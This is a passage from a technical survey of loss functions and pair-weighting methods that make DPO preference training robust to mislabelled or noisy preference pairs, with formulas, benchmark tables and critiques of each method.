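Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing ε by cross-validation. This can work even if the held-out labels are noisy, because random flips at a rate of 0.2 shrink a 5-point difference in accuracy to 3 points on average but don't change which model is better. Cross-validation can fail when the labels are systematically biased. In the earlier example, a judge who favoured long responses chose the better response in only 42% of the labels. With ε̂ = 0.2, rDPO would lower the optimal probability for the better response from 0.42 to 0.37, strengthening the wrong preference. Held-out labels from the same judge would not reveal the mistake.

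### Dr. DPO: trusting the pairs that fit

Dr. DPO, the method of Wu and colleagues, needs no noise rate. It replaces the average loss with

loss = −β′ · log [average of σ(u)^(1/β′)]

Its gradient is DPO's with an additional pair weight:

w = σ(u)^(1/β′) / average of σ(u)^(1/β′)

If two pairs have DPO losses of 0.1 and 1.0, their weights are 1.42 and 0.58 at the default β′ of 1, and almost exactly 2 and 0 at β′ = 0.1. As β′ grows, all weights approach 1 and the method becomes plain DPO. All pairs have equal weight at the start of training, so the method can discount a pair with a flipped label only after the policy has learned from other pairs to rank its two responses correctly.

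The "Dr." in Dr. DPO stands for "distributionally robustifying", which is slightly misleading. Distributionally robust optimisation normally trains on the worst reweighting of the data within some distance of the original, and so emphasises high-loss examples. Dr. DPO instead uses the reweighting that makes the recorded labels most probable, and so gives high-loss examples less weight.

At Dr. DPO's default setting, β′ = 1, minimising the loss means maximising the average of p. If 74% of the labels on similar pairs favour one response, the average is 0.74p + 0.26(1 − p), which rises until p reaches 1. Random label flips at a rate below one half don't change which response has the majority, so they don't change this optimum. But the optimum is p = 1 for any majority, however small, so Dr. DPO at this setting, unlike rDPO, cannot recover how strong a preference was.

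The method takes one extra line of code, but it computes the average over a training batch. If a batch holds one pair, that pair's weight is always 1 and the method has no effect. The same happens when a developer saves memory by processing pairs one at a time, unless the program computes the average across the whole batch.

Wu and colleagues included these losses in the HH experiment described earlier, with one epoch of training.

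| | Accuracy, no added flips | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.63% | 55.23% | 54.36% | 49.00% |
| cDPO | 63.48% | 55.31% | 51.46% | 45.68% |
| rDPO | 64.37% | 57.11% | 52.15% | 53.54% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.22% | 58.83% | 56.67% | 61.65% |

Dr. DPO had the highest accuracy both with and without the added flips. The flips lowered its accuracy by 7.4 points and DPO's by 8.4, so most of its lead over DPO existed before they were added. The win rates are harder to interpret, because Dr. DPO's rose by 5 points when 40% of labels were flipped, even though its accuracy fell. The random flips may have acted as regularisation, or the win rates may vary a lot between runs.

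In other tests, Dr. DPO beat DPO by 63.7% to 59.1% with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and by 71.3% to 46.7% on TL;DR at a sampling temperature of 0.5. With 40% of labels flipped, DPO and Dr. DPO produced policies about equally far from the reference model (KL divergences of 8.3 and 8.0), so Dr. DPO's gains did not come from moving further away.

### ROPO: a similar loss, plus filtering

ROPO, from Liang and colleagues, combines a noise-tolerant loss with filtering and new responses. The loss is

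c · [L(u) + α · σ(−u)], where c = 4α / (1 + α)²

The second term is 1 − p, and its gradient weight is p(1 − p). Apart from a factor common to the whole batch, this is Dr. DPO's weight at β′ = 1, so the two methods discount pairs similarly. Liang and colleagues prove that randomly flipping labels at a rate below one half leaves the second term's optimum unchanged, again because minimising the term treats any majority preference as certain. They keep some of the ordinary DPO loss to soften this effect, partly out of concern for minority views. In their main experiments they set α to 14, so the second term dominated.

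Between rounds of training, ROPO discards the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. For each discarded pair, it samples several new responses to the prompt from the current policy. It pairs each new response with each of the two original responses, always labelling the original as better, and keeps only the new pair with the lowest loss. This preserves the prompt, but the method relies on even the originally rejected response being better than the policy's own, which becomes doubtful once the policy has improved on its data.

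The win rates below come from the same experiments as the DPO results by Liang and colleagues in the section on wrong labels.

| | ROPO, no added flips | ROPO, 20% flipped | ROPO, 40% flipped | rDPO, 40% flipped | DPO, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% | 83.2% | 82.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | 68.9% | 69.4% | 66.7% | 55.9% | 54.0% |
| Mistral-7B, TL;DR | 79.0% | 77.8% | 75.8% | 52.6% | 49.6% |
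| Llama-2-7B, TL;DR | 78.8% | 78.0% | 79.2% | 46.0% | 35.2% |

ROPO's performance barely declined as label noise increased. On TL;DR, it also led DPO by at least 16 points even without artificially flipped labels, and errors in the original labels may not fully explain so large a gap.

An ablation with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback added the components one at a time. With 40% of labels flipped, the new loss raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%, filtering raised it to 88.1%, and the new responses lowered it to 87.7%. The loss contributed about twice as much as filtering in this test, although Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part. Filtering may matter more over several epochs. With 20% of the TL;DR labels flipped, ROPO's Llama model had a win rate of only 58.4% after one epoch, compared with 74.0% when none were flipped, but it reached 78.0% after three.

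### DPO-PRO: the worst case for uncertain preferences

DPO-PRO, described in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025), starts from an estimate q of the probability that labellers prefer the first response, which an ordinary label does not provide. A developer can estimate q by averaging several votes, querying a judge model repeatedly or converting reward-model scores with the Bradley-Terry formula.

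The method then assumes that q may be wrong by up to √(ρq(1 − q)), where ρ sets the size of the allowed error, and moves q in whichever direction makes the policy's loss worse. If the policy favours the first response, q goes down; if it favours the second, q goes up. Probabilities stay between 0 and 1. When neither limit applies, the result is

loss = qL(u) + (1 − q)L(−u) + √(ρq(1 − q)) · |u|

The last term penalises large margins in either direction, most heavily when q is near one half. With ρ at 0.1, if 80% of labellers prefer the first response, the best margin falls from 1.39 to 0.72. If the share is between 35% and 65%, the best margin is zero, so the policy learns no preference from that pair, whereas Dr. DPO at its default setting would eventually make the policy certain of one.

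If q is 0 or 1, the penalty disappears and DPO-PRO becomes plain DPO. DPO-PRO therefore has no advantage over DPO on a dataset with one label per pair, unless the developer first smooths the labels as cDPO does.

Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback, using preference probabilities from a reward model. They mixed each probability p with 1 − p at rates of 0.3 and 0.6. They then used GPT-4o-mini to compare the trained models' responses with the dataset's chosen responses.

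| Win rate | No added noise | Rate 0.3 | Rate 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.8% | 36.2% | 27.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 44.9% | 38.8% | 25.5% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 43.2% | 35.2% | 28.8% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 40.3% | 33.5% | 28.0% |

DPO-PRO won only at a noise rate of 0.6, where the training signal favours the wrong response on average, so a method that learns less from the data has an advantage. When responses were judged by the reward model, DPO-PRO with a small ρ also won without added noise, but it was again behind both alternatives at a noise rate of 0.3. The batch size was 2, so Dr. DPO had very little to average over.

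Their second test was based on a maternal health programme run by the nonprofit ARMMAN. Health workers can phone only a few mothers each week, so a language model turns an instruction such as "prioritise young and low-income beneficiaries" into a reward function used to choose whom to call. A judge model compared the simulated outcomes of each pair of functions ten times, which supplied q. The dataset had 9,500 pairs for 190 instructions. After training Llama 3 8B, they measured how often its reward functions led to better outcomes than the functions in the dataset.

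| Win rate | No added noise | Rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 40.0% | 54.8% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 35.3% | 63.9% |

Plain DPO won clearly until noise was added, then lost clearly. Robustness alone cannot explain why noise raised DPO-PRO's win rate by 29 points, since a robust method's win rate should at best stay the same. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, repeated the task with Phi-3-mini and did not find the same reversal. DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.1 beat DPO by 17.7% to 15.4% without added noise and by 14.4% to 13.8% with it. Every method improved with added noise when measured by human-designed reward functions. The team suggests that the judge's labels were already unreliable and that the extra noise discouraged overfitting to them.

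### FA-DPO: flips that depend on the pair

Annotators probably make more mistakes on long or difficult responses than on short, simple ones. Flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), which Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, propose, estimates a separate flip probability ε for each pair:

loss = −log [(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

The expression in brackets is the probability of the recorded label after a possible flip. With the same ε for every pair, this is the exact likelihood that cDPO approximates. Its gradient weight is

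σ(−u) · (1 − 2ε)p / [(1 − 2ε)p + ε]

If ε is zero, this loss is the same as DPO's. If ε is one half, the pair has no influence, and above one half the update favours the response marked as rejected. With a correct ε, training on noisy labels has the same optimum as training on clean ones, as it does with rDPO. Unlike rDPO's loss, this one never goes below zero, and a pair's gradient fades when the policy strongly prefers the response marked as rejected.

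FA-DPO predicts ε with logistic regression on six features: the average and the absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities and implicit rewards. After a warm-up for this small model, training alternates between it and the policy. This adds little overhead because policy training already computes the log-probabilities.

The guarantees are circular, because the proof that the policy learns the right preferences assumes correct flip probabilities, and the proof that the flip probabilities converge assumes a correct policy. If 74% of labels favour a response, the true preference could be 74% with no flips or 90% with a flip rate of 0.2, and it is impossible to tell which from the labels alone.

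The features also stay the same if the two responses swap places. FA-DPO can therefore learn that labels are less reliable when lengths differ greatly, but not that a judge flips only the votes for the shorter response, a length bias that can reverse a preference.

In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues trained Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback and on HH_Golden, a version of HH with a much wider gap between chosen and rejected responses. They used a randomly initialised logistic model to select which labels to flip.

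| Preference accuracy | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped | HH_Golden, no added flips | HH_Golden, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2% | 51.9% | 98.9% | 58.6% |
| cDPO | 67.2% | 53.9% | 99.2% | 60.9% |
| rDPO | 70.1% | 47.7% | 96.8% | 56.8% |
| ROPO | 70.8% | 54.1% | 98.8% | 62.0% |
| FA-DPO | 73.1% | 70.8% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

On UltraFeedback, rDPO's accuracy fell below random guessing when the label flips followed a pattern, while FA-DPO's hardly declined. With Llama-3.1-8B and 40% of labels flipped, FA-DPO's accuracy was 78.9% and DPO's was 65.0%. The simulation favours FA-DPO because the flips came from the same type of model that FA-DPO uses to detect them. A label was also flipped whenever its predicted probability of being flipped passed 0.8, which makes the errors unusually predictable. Xu and colleagues tried to offset this by giving FA-DPO only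 the length features. On the original UltraFeedback labels, FA-DPO's accuracy was 4.8 points higher than DPO's, but its win rate was no better (66.9% against 67.0%).

Winsorized DPO (wDPO), from March 2026, also applies different corrections to different kinds of noise. In statistics, winsorising means replacing extreme values with a set limit rather than deleting them. If a training loss is capped, a pair whose loss is above the cap contributes no gradient, which has the same effect as deleting it. Capping the pair's gradient weight instead would leave it some influence.

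### Hard pairs look like wrong labels

The next table compares the total weight of a pair when the policy ranks it against its label (u = −3), ranks neither response higher (u = 0) or ranks it in agreement with its label (u = 3). DPO-PRO is absent because it needs soft labels.

| Total weight in the gradient | u = −3 | u = 0 | u = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
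| rDPO, ε = 0.2 | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1, average p of 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| FA-DPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

cDPO and rDPO still give the most weight to the pair that contradicts the policy, as DPO does. Dr. DPO, ROPO and FA-DPO give more to the pair with a margin of zero.

How sensible this discounting is depends on the noise rate and on how good the policy already is. Suppose the policy's probabilities are accurate and 20% of labels flip at random. By Bayes' rule, 83% of the labels at u = −3 are then flips, so discounting them affects far more wrong labels than correct ones. At a noise rate of 5%, only 51% are flips, so nearly half of the discounted labels are correct.

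The policy's probabilities are least accurate on the pairs it most needs to learn from. If the starting model has learned a common misconception, a correct label that rejects the misconception may have a high loss, and so may an incorrect label on a question the model would answer correctly. Dr. DPO gives both pairs the same weight if their margins are equal. Down-weighting the correct pair makes the policy less likely to unlearn the misconception. Dr. DPO can also down-weight the consistent preferences of a small group of labellers, because these can have a high loss under a policy that has learned the majority's preferences.

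Filtering out high-loss pairs can also discard many good ones. Liang and colleagues found that 60% of the TL;DR pairs in the top 20% by ROPO loss had flipped labels, so the filter would also remove the 40% that did not. With the DPO loss, only about 34% were flipped. Removing a fixed 20% of pairs, as they do, is riskier on cleaner data, because if only 5% of labels are wrong, at least three quarters of the discarded pairs must be correct.

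To estimate how many of the discounted pairs were labelled correctly, a developer can have people relabel a random sample of them. If most of the new labels match the originals, the method is mostly removing difficult examples rather than errors, and a larger β′ or a filter that removes fewer pairs would be better.

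## Weighting and filtering pairs by a fixed rule

Dr. DPO, ROPO and FA-DPO change how much each pair counts as a by-product of a new loss. A developer can also choose the pair weight w directly and leave the rest of DPO alone:

loss = −w log σ(u)

Filtering is weighting with w set to 1 for the pairs to keep and 0 for the others. The methods below calculate w from a formula that stays the same throughout training, whereas those in the next section learn it. Depending on the method, the formula uses the policy's current ranking of the two responses, the probability the policy gives them, an outside reward model's scores, the responses' perplexity, or an estimate of whether the label is right. One recent method weights individual tokens.

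If w does not depend on θ, a pair's total weight in the gradient is w(1 − p). Under plain gradient descent, doubling every w is the same as doubling the learning rate, so only the relative weights of the pairs matter. If w depends on the policy, the developer must decide whether to differentiate it or treat it as a constant at each step.

### The policy's current ranking

FocalPO, which Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, adapted from a loss used in computer vision, sets w = p^γ. The weight is close to 1 when the policy agrees with the label and falls towards 0 when it strongly disagrees. With w held constant, the total weight is

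p^γ · (1 − p)

If the gradient also passes through w, the product rule adds a term. Since the derivative of p with respect to u is p(1 − p), the derivative of −p^γ log p is

−γp^γ(1 − p) log p − p^γ(1 − p)

and the total weight becomes

p^γ · (1 − p) · (1 + γ log p)

When log p is below −1/γ, the last factor is negative and the update makes the chosen response less likely relative to the rejected one, because −p^γ log p falls back to zero as p approaches zero.

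Liu and colleagues let the gradient pass through w, but they set γ to 0.05, so the reversal starts only at log p = −20, or a margin of about −20. With the β of 0.01 they used for Mistral, the policy would have to move the log-ratio 2,000 nats in the wrong direction to get there. The reversal therefore doesn't matter at their setting. At γ = 1 it would start at p = 0.37, which many pairs could reach, so a developer who raises γ should treat w as a constant when computing the gradient.

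| Total weight in the gradient | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| FocalPO, γ = 0.05, as published | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| FocalPO, γ = 0.05, w held constant | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| w = σ(u), held constant | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| w = σ(u), gradient through w | −0.12 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

A weight of σ(u) is what FocalPO uses with γ = 1 and, apart from a factor common to the batch, what Dr. DPO uses with β′ = 1. This weight changes DPO a great deal, but the published FocalPO, with γ = 0.05, hardly changes it. It still gives the wrongly ranked pair about seven times the weight of the correctly ranked one, compared with nine times for DPO. Its weight peaks at a margin of about −2.2, not near zero as Liu and colleagues describe, and is within 12% of DPO's for any pair with p above 0.3.

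The reported gains are large for such a small change. On AlpacaEval 2, FocalPO raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from DPO's 48.2% to 54.7%, and that of a Mistral-7B model trained on UltraFeedback from 20.6% to 22.5%. SimPO scored 53.7% and 21.5% on the same two models. On Arena-Hard, FocalPO led DPO by only 1.5 points for Llama and 0.7 for Mistral. Part of the AlpacaEval gain may come from differences between runs or in the learning rate, which the team chose separately for each method on Llama.

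### The probability of the responses

Many datasets contain responses that the policy would almost never write. Weighted preference optimisation (*WPO*; Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives less weight to pairs containing such responses. The weighting is based on a thought experiment in which a developer repeatedly samples two responses from the current policy and keeps the pair only if the dataset already has a label for it. Each pair would then appear in proportion to the product of its two responses' probabilities, π_θ(y⁺|x) · π_θ(y⁻|x). Weighting the existing pairs by this product should have the same effect without any sampling.

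Whole-response probabilities are far too small to use as weights. For the two responses in the SimPO example, with log-probabilities of −48 and −45, the product is e^(−93). WPO therefore averages the log-probabilities over tokens, as SimPO does, which gives a weight of e^(−1.2) · e^(−1.5), or about 0.067. The averaged weights are usable but no longer reproduce the sampling process exactly.

A model is more confident on some prompts than on others, so the averages alone would give unequal weights even to its own responses. WPO therefore divides each token's probability by the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible tokens at that position. This sum is the average probability of a token sampled from the model. If two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, the sum is 0.5 and either token gets a ratio of 1. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the sum is 0.82 and the ratios are 1.10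 and 0.12. WPO treats the resulting weight as a constant when it computes the gradient.

Zhou and colleagues ran each experiment with five random seeds. With UltraFeedback pairs written by other models, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 20.6% with DPO to 24.4% for Mistral-7B, and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Standard deviations were 0.5 to 1.4 points. Without the correction for confidence, Mistral reached only 22.0%. When the data also included the starting model's own responses, the gain for Llama shrank to 1.6 points, as expected from the argument, but the gain for Mistral was 4.1 points, slightly more than before.

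Weighting by the rejected response alone worked about as well as weighting by both responses, while weighting by the chosen response alone was worse than DPO in most settings. The benefit therefore comes mainly from training against rejected responses that the policy might generate. WPO also has a mechanism that DPO lacks. A pair's weight tends to fall as training makes its rejected response less likely, which may limit how far the policy goes on suppressing that response.

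WPO reduced Llama's accuracy in mathematics more than DPO did. On GSM8K, accuracy was 75.8% before preference training, 74.7% after DPO and 72.0% after WPO. With the mixed data, it was 75.1% after DPO and 66.7% after WPO. WPO also does not detect wrong labels, so a pair with a flipped label keeps its full weight if both responses are likely.

### An outside reward gap

In *Reward Difference Optimization* (RDO), a separate reward model supplies what a label leaves out, the size of the difference in quality. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Difference Optimization For Sample Reweighting In Offline RLHF*, set

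w = [r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)]^α

with α between 0 and 1. If two pairs have reward gaps of 0.25 and 4, their weights are 0.5 and 2 at α = 0.5. At α = 1 the weights equal the gaps, and at α = 0 the method is plain DPO.

The formula needs a rule for pairs in which the reward model scores the rejected response higher. At α = 0.5 it would take the square root of a negative number. At α = 1 the weight would be negative, and the loss could fall without limit as the policy shifted towards the rejected response. Such pairs are common, since a reward model built on Alpaca-7B matched only 67.5% of the labels in HH's test set. A developer could give these pairs a weight of zero, so that RDO would filter pairs as well as weight them.

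Wang and colleagues trained a difference model to better measure the gap between two responses, taking both together as input and outputting one number. Extra loss terms push this number to be zero for identical responses and to change sign when the responses are swapped. The model matched 71.5% of the test labels, compared with 70.8% without those terms.

RDO's gains over plain DPO were small. The team trained Alpaca-7B with weights from an ordinary reward model, then had three language models compare its responses with plain DPO's on 300 prompts and took the majority vote. RDO won 41.7% and lost 37.3% on HH, and won 49.7% and lost 42.3% on TL;DR. With so few prompts, either lead could be chance. RDO helped RRHF, an older ranking loss, much more (79.0% wins against 16.3% losses on HH), perhaps because DPO already weights its pairs. Xiao and colleagues also found that pairing the best of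 many responses with the very worst was not the best choice, so favouring wide gaps has a limit.

### Perplexity

PerpCorrect, from Kong, Xu and colleagues, in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, goes further than down-weighting and reverses the labels it judges to be wrong. It relies on perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is low for text that a model finds likely. For each pair, a separate copy of the language model computes

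d = log perplexity of the chosen response − log perplexity of the rejected response

where both calculations include the prompt. A high d means that the model finds the chosen response less likely, which suggests a flipped label. At first the differences for correct and flipped labels overlap completely, so the method needs some training to separate them:

1. Train the copy with DPO on about 50 pairs whose labels people have checked.
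2. Compute d for every pair in the noisy dataset and fit two bell curves to the values, one for correct labels and one for flipped ones.
3. Add the pairs with the lowest d to the training data as they are, and those with the highest d with their labels reversed.
4. Repeat with more pairs each time, then reverse every label whose d is above the point where the curves cross.

Suppose the curves have means of −m and m and the same standard deviation s. They cross at

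(s² / 2m) · log[(1 − ε) / ε]

Half the labels at this point are wrong, and above it, reversing a label is right more often than not. If m = s and ε = 0.2, the point is at 0.69s, and reversing the labels above it reduces the noise rate from 20% to about 11%. If further training doubles m, the remaining rate is below 2%. Most of the benefit therefore depends on how well the copy separates the two groups.

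Kong and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in an easier version of HH and measured the preference accuracy of Llama-2-7B. It was 94.9% with PerpCorrect followed by DPO, 90.5% with rDPO, 65.6% with cDPO and 53.2% with DPO alone. On OpenAssistant conversations, the 2.7-billion-parameter phi-2 reached 68.5% with PerpCorrect and 52.4% with DPO. In a test with Llama at the same 40% noise rate, accuracy rose from 81.4% with 10 checked pairs to 95.4% with 50 and 96.0% with 200.

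Checking fifty pairs takes little work, but repeatedly training the copy takes a lot of compute because it is as large as the policy. The labels in these tests were also flipped at random. If the people who check the pairs share the original labellers' bias, PerpCorrect will learn that bias and may reverse correct labels to match it.

### The probability that a label is right

Robust Preference Optimization (RPO), since renamed RE-PO, estimates how reliable each annotator is while the policy trains. Write 1 − ε for an annotator's reliability. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use Bayes' rule to compute the probability that a recorded label is right:

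w = (1 − ε)p / [(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

The remaining weight goes to the opposite label, so the loss has two sides:

loss = −w log σ(u) − (1 − w) log σ(−u)

After each step, RE-PO moves its estimate of an annotator's reliability towards the average w of that annotator's labels in the batch. If the dataset does not record who gave each label, RE-PO treats all labels as coming from one annotator.

The pull towards the chosen response is w(1 − p) − (1 − w)p, which simplifies to w − p. If p = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, then w is 0.5, so the label is as likely to be wrong as right, and the pull is 0.4, compared with 0.9 for DPO. With the DPO loss, w is always greater than p while ε is below one half, so RE-PO weakens the update on suspect labels but does not reverse it, although Cao and colleagues write that a low w turns the update towards the opposite preference. Substituting the formula for w into w −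 p gives exactly the gradient weight of FA-DPO with the same ε, so RE-PO's real novelty is a separate noise rate for each annotator.

On UltraFeedback prompts with the models' own responses, RE-PO raised DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On MultiPref, which has 227 identified annotators and is a better test of the idea, the same models improved from 28.8% to 31.8% and from 36.7% to 41.1%.

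The Mistral result depends on an initial reliability of 0.9. Starting at 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 gave 30.9% to 31.4%, which is still above DPO but less than half the gain over it. In an outside test with Qwen2.5-7B, reported in *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), RE-PO did worse than plain DPO on six of seven prompt sets, so its advantage may not carry over to other models and settings.

PLC-DPO allows for three possibilities: the label is correct, the label is flipped, or neither response is clearly better. It mixes the DPO loss, the same loss with the label reversed, and a loss that pulls the margin towards zero. The mix depends on how many standard deviations a pair's margin lies from the running average of all margins. Unlike RE-PO, PLC-DPO can reverse a pair's update. Across 57 combinations of model, training data and benchmark, its average win rate against DPO was 60.5%, compared with 55.5%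 for the next-best method. Because it compares each margin with the average, a pair can count as evidence of a flipped label even when the policy agrees with that label. This happens, for example, to a pair with a margin of 1 when the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Cho and colleagues limit this risk by starting with ordinary DPO and correcting only pairs for which one of the three possibilities clearly dominates.

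### Single tokens

A pair weight treats every word of a response alike, even if one wrong name makes the whole answer worse. PORT, from Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, places a weight on each token position t inside the sigmoid:

loss = −log σ(β · Σ w_t δ_t)

Here δ_t is the policy's change in log-probability from the reference model for the chosen response's token at position t, minus the change for the rejected response's token there. With every w_t equal to 1, this is DPO. PORT ranks all the tokens in a batch by probability under the policy and sets

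w_t = c · exp[ρ(F⁺_t − F⁻_t)]

where F⁺_t and F⁻_t are the two tokens' ranks on a scale from 0 to 1. A position therefore counts for less if the policy finds the rejected token much likelier than the chosen one. The weights act as constants in the gradient.

With the published settings, c = 1.5 and ρ = 0.3, every weight lies between 1.11 and 2.02, so PORT never gives a token a smaller coefficient than DPO does. Its average weight of roughly 1.5 has much the same effect as increasing β by 50%, which could explain part of any gain over DPO. PORT also pairs tokens by position, which is arbitrary because the tenth token of one response need not correspond to the tenth token of the other.

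Zhu and colleagues tested PORT on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions, after flipping 30% of the labels. With Llama-2-7B, PORT's win rate was 67.6%, compared with 56.8% for DPO, 61.6% for Dr. DPO and 64.8% for SamS, a method that filters pairs. With Qwen3-4B, PORT's win rate (53.6%) was well above DPO's (46.3%) but level with SamS's (53.8%). On HH with 40% of labels flipped at random, the share of safe responses was 0.53 for PORT and 0.38 for DPO. When flips were more likely for responses of similar quality, PORT's share was 0.49 and DPO's was still 0.38. PORT needs more than one pair per batch to rank tokens well. The win rate of a 0.5-billion-parameter model rose from 39.1% with one pair per batch to 42.8% with four and 44.3% with 16.

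Their theory also shows when discounting pairs can do harm. Under random flips, it guarantees an improvement only if the noise rate exceeds the average of 1 − p. That average is one half at the start of training, so the condition fails for any noise rate below 50%, and discounting a pair then removes more correct signal than noise. At a noise rate of 20%, the condition holds only once the policy gives labels an average probability above 0.8. This is a reason to start with ordinary DPO, as PLC-DPO does.

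### Easy pairs or hard pairs

DPO puts the most weight on pairs that the policy ranks wrongly, but Liu and colleagues argue for emphasising pairs it already ranks correctly. They cite *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, which found that DPO rarely corrects a wrong ranking despite the extra weight. In their own test, FocalPO did better than DPO, and a factor that emphasised wrongly ranked pairs did worse. But that factor was 1 − p, a much stronger change than FocalPO's p^0.05, so the test did not compare the two directions at equal strength.

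Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) give stronger evidence against hard pairs in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment: The Hidden Risks of Difficult Examples*. They split a dataset in half, trained a model with DPO on each half and measured its loss on the other. They did this three times and ranked the pairs by average loss. This measures difficulty better than the current policy's p, because the models have not seen the pairs they score and so cannot have memorised their labels. The order in which models learned 300 test pairs was also similar across four models and different samples of training data, so difficulty is partly a property of the pair.

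Their method, Selective DPO, trains on only the easier pairs. Keeping half of UltraFeedback gave these results on AlpacaEval 2:

| | Mistral-7B: length-controlled | Mistral-7B: raw | Llama-3-8B: length-controlled | Llama-3-8B: raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 12.5% | 18.2% | 15.5% |
| WPO | 24.4% | 23.7% | 23.1% | 22.2% |
| Selective DPO | 27.1% | 28.9% | 24.9% | 25.3% |

The DPO baseline for Mistral is weak. Zhou and colleagues reached 20.6% with plain DPO from a similar Mistral model, and against that baseline the 12-point gain would be roughly half as large. Selective DPO also tends to produce longer responses, so the length-controlled scores are fairer. It still improved on DPO with half the pairs. Training on the easy pairs in random order worked about as well as going from easy to hard, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs.

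Gao and colleagues conclude that hard pairs are mainly beyond the model's ability, not mislabelled. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% in a small, high-quality dataset did not help. That rules out errors in most of those labels, but a large minority could still be wrong, because if 30% were wrong, reversing all of them would leave 70% wrong. Reversing only the labels that disagreed with a reward model's ranking raised Mistral's score on UltraFeedback from 15.1% to 15.4%. This small gain is better evidence that labelling errors are not the main reason pairs are hard.

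Tests on models of different sizes support their explanation. With Qwen2.5 on the small dataset, the best share of pairs to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model. A fixed cut-off of 50% could therefore discard many useful pairs for a larger model.

*RMO* (Ru, Huang and Zhang, 2026) removes a narrower group of pairs, those that the starting model ranks wrongly and that a model trained on the full dataset ranks even more wrongly. This keeps hard pairs that training begins to correct. Ru, Huang and Zhang also intend to keep fewer pairs with small margins, but their printed formula keeps those pairs most often, so a reimplementation would need to reverse the formula. On models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, the method raised length-controlled win rate by an average of 3.4 points. It also rearranges batches and adds a loss term, so the filter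 accounts for only part of that gain.

DPO's emphasis on hard pairs makes most sense when the labels are reliable, the model is large enough to learn the distinction, and the mistake matters, as with checked corrections of a common misconception or an unsafe answer. Giving hard pairs less weight makes more sense for small models, noisy labels and training beyond one epoch, when a policy may start to memorise errors. Average win rates on general instructions may not reveal the loss of a rare skill that only a few hard pairs teach.

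Selective DPO's ranking step takes about as much compute as three extra epochs of DPO, plus the compute for scoring the pairs. A smaller model can rank the pairs with less compute. A ranking from a 3-billion-parameter model still helped a 7-billion-parameter model, though less than the larger model's own ranking did.

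## Weights learned with meta-gradients

The best weight for hard pairs depends on the labels and the model, so any fixed rule will help on some datasets and hurt on others. A developer can instead learn the rule by measuring how changes in the pair weights affect the policy's loss on held-out pairs. Each pair's weight is then a function w_φ(s), where s is a short list of numbers describing the pair, such as its current margin, and φ is the function's adjustable parameters.

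### The bilevel loop

Learning φ is a bilevel problem. The inner problem trains the policy on the weighted pairs, and the outer problem looks for the φ that gives the trained policy the lowest loss on a separate meta-set. An exact solution would require training a policy from start to finish for every φ. Practical methods look only one step ahead:

1. Draw a batch of training pairs and compute their weights with the current φ.
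2. Take a trial step on the weighted DPO loss, keeping a copy of the old parameters.
3. Measure the outer loss of the trial policy on pairs from the meta-set.
4. Adjust φ to lower that loss, using its gradient through the trial step.
5. Go back to the old parameters, recompute the weights and take the real step.

Meta-Weight-Net, a 2019 method for classifiers with noisy labels, used the same loop. Some DPO methods skip the trial update and measure the outer loss after a real one.

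### Which pairs gain weight

Let g_i be the gradient of pair i's DPO loss, n the number of pairs in the batch and α the learning rate. The trial step is

θ′ = θ − (α/n) · Σ w_i g_i

Raising w_i by a small amount moves θ′ by that amount times −(α/n) g_i. If M is the outer loss and G is its gradient at θ′, the chain rule gives

∂M/∂w_i = −(α/n) · G·g_i

The weights depend on φ, so the meta-gradient is

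∇_φ M = −(α/n) · Σ (G·g_i) ∇_φ w_i

This treats the features s as constants. The update moves φ against the meta-gradient, so it raises the weight of pairs with a positive G·g_i. Because G and g_i are both gradients of losses, a positive dot product means that a step that lowers the pair's loss also lowers the outer loss. If the dot product is negative, training on the pair makes the policy worse on the meta-set, and the pair loses weight.

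When the outer loss is also a DPO loss, the dot product has a more specific form. Let d be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability minus that of the rejected one. Then

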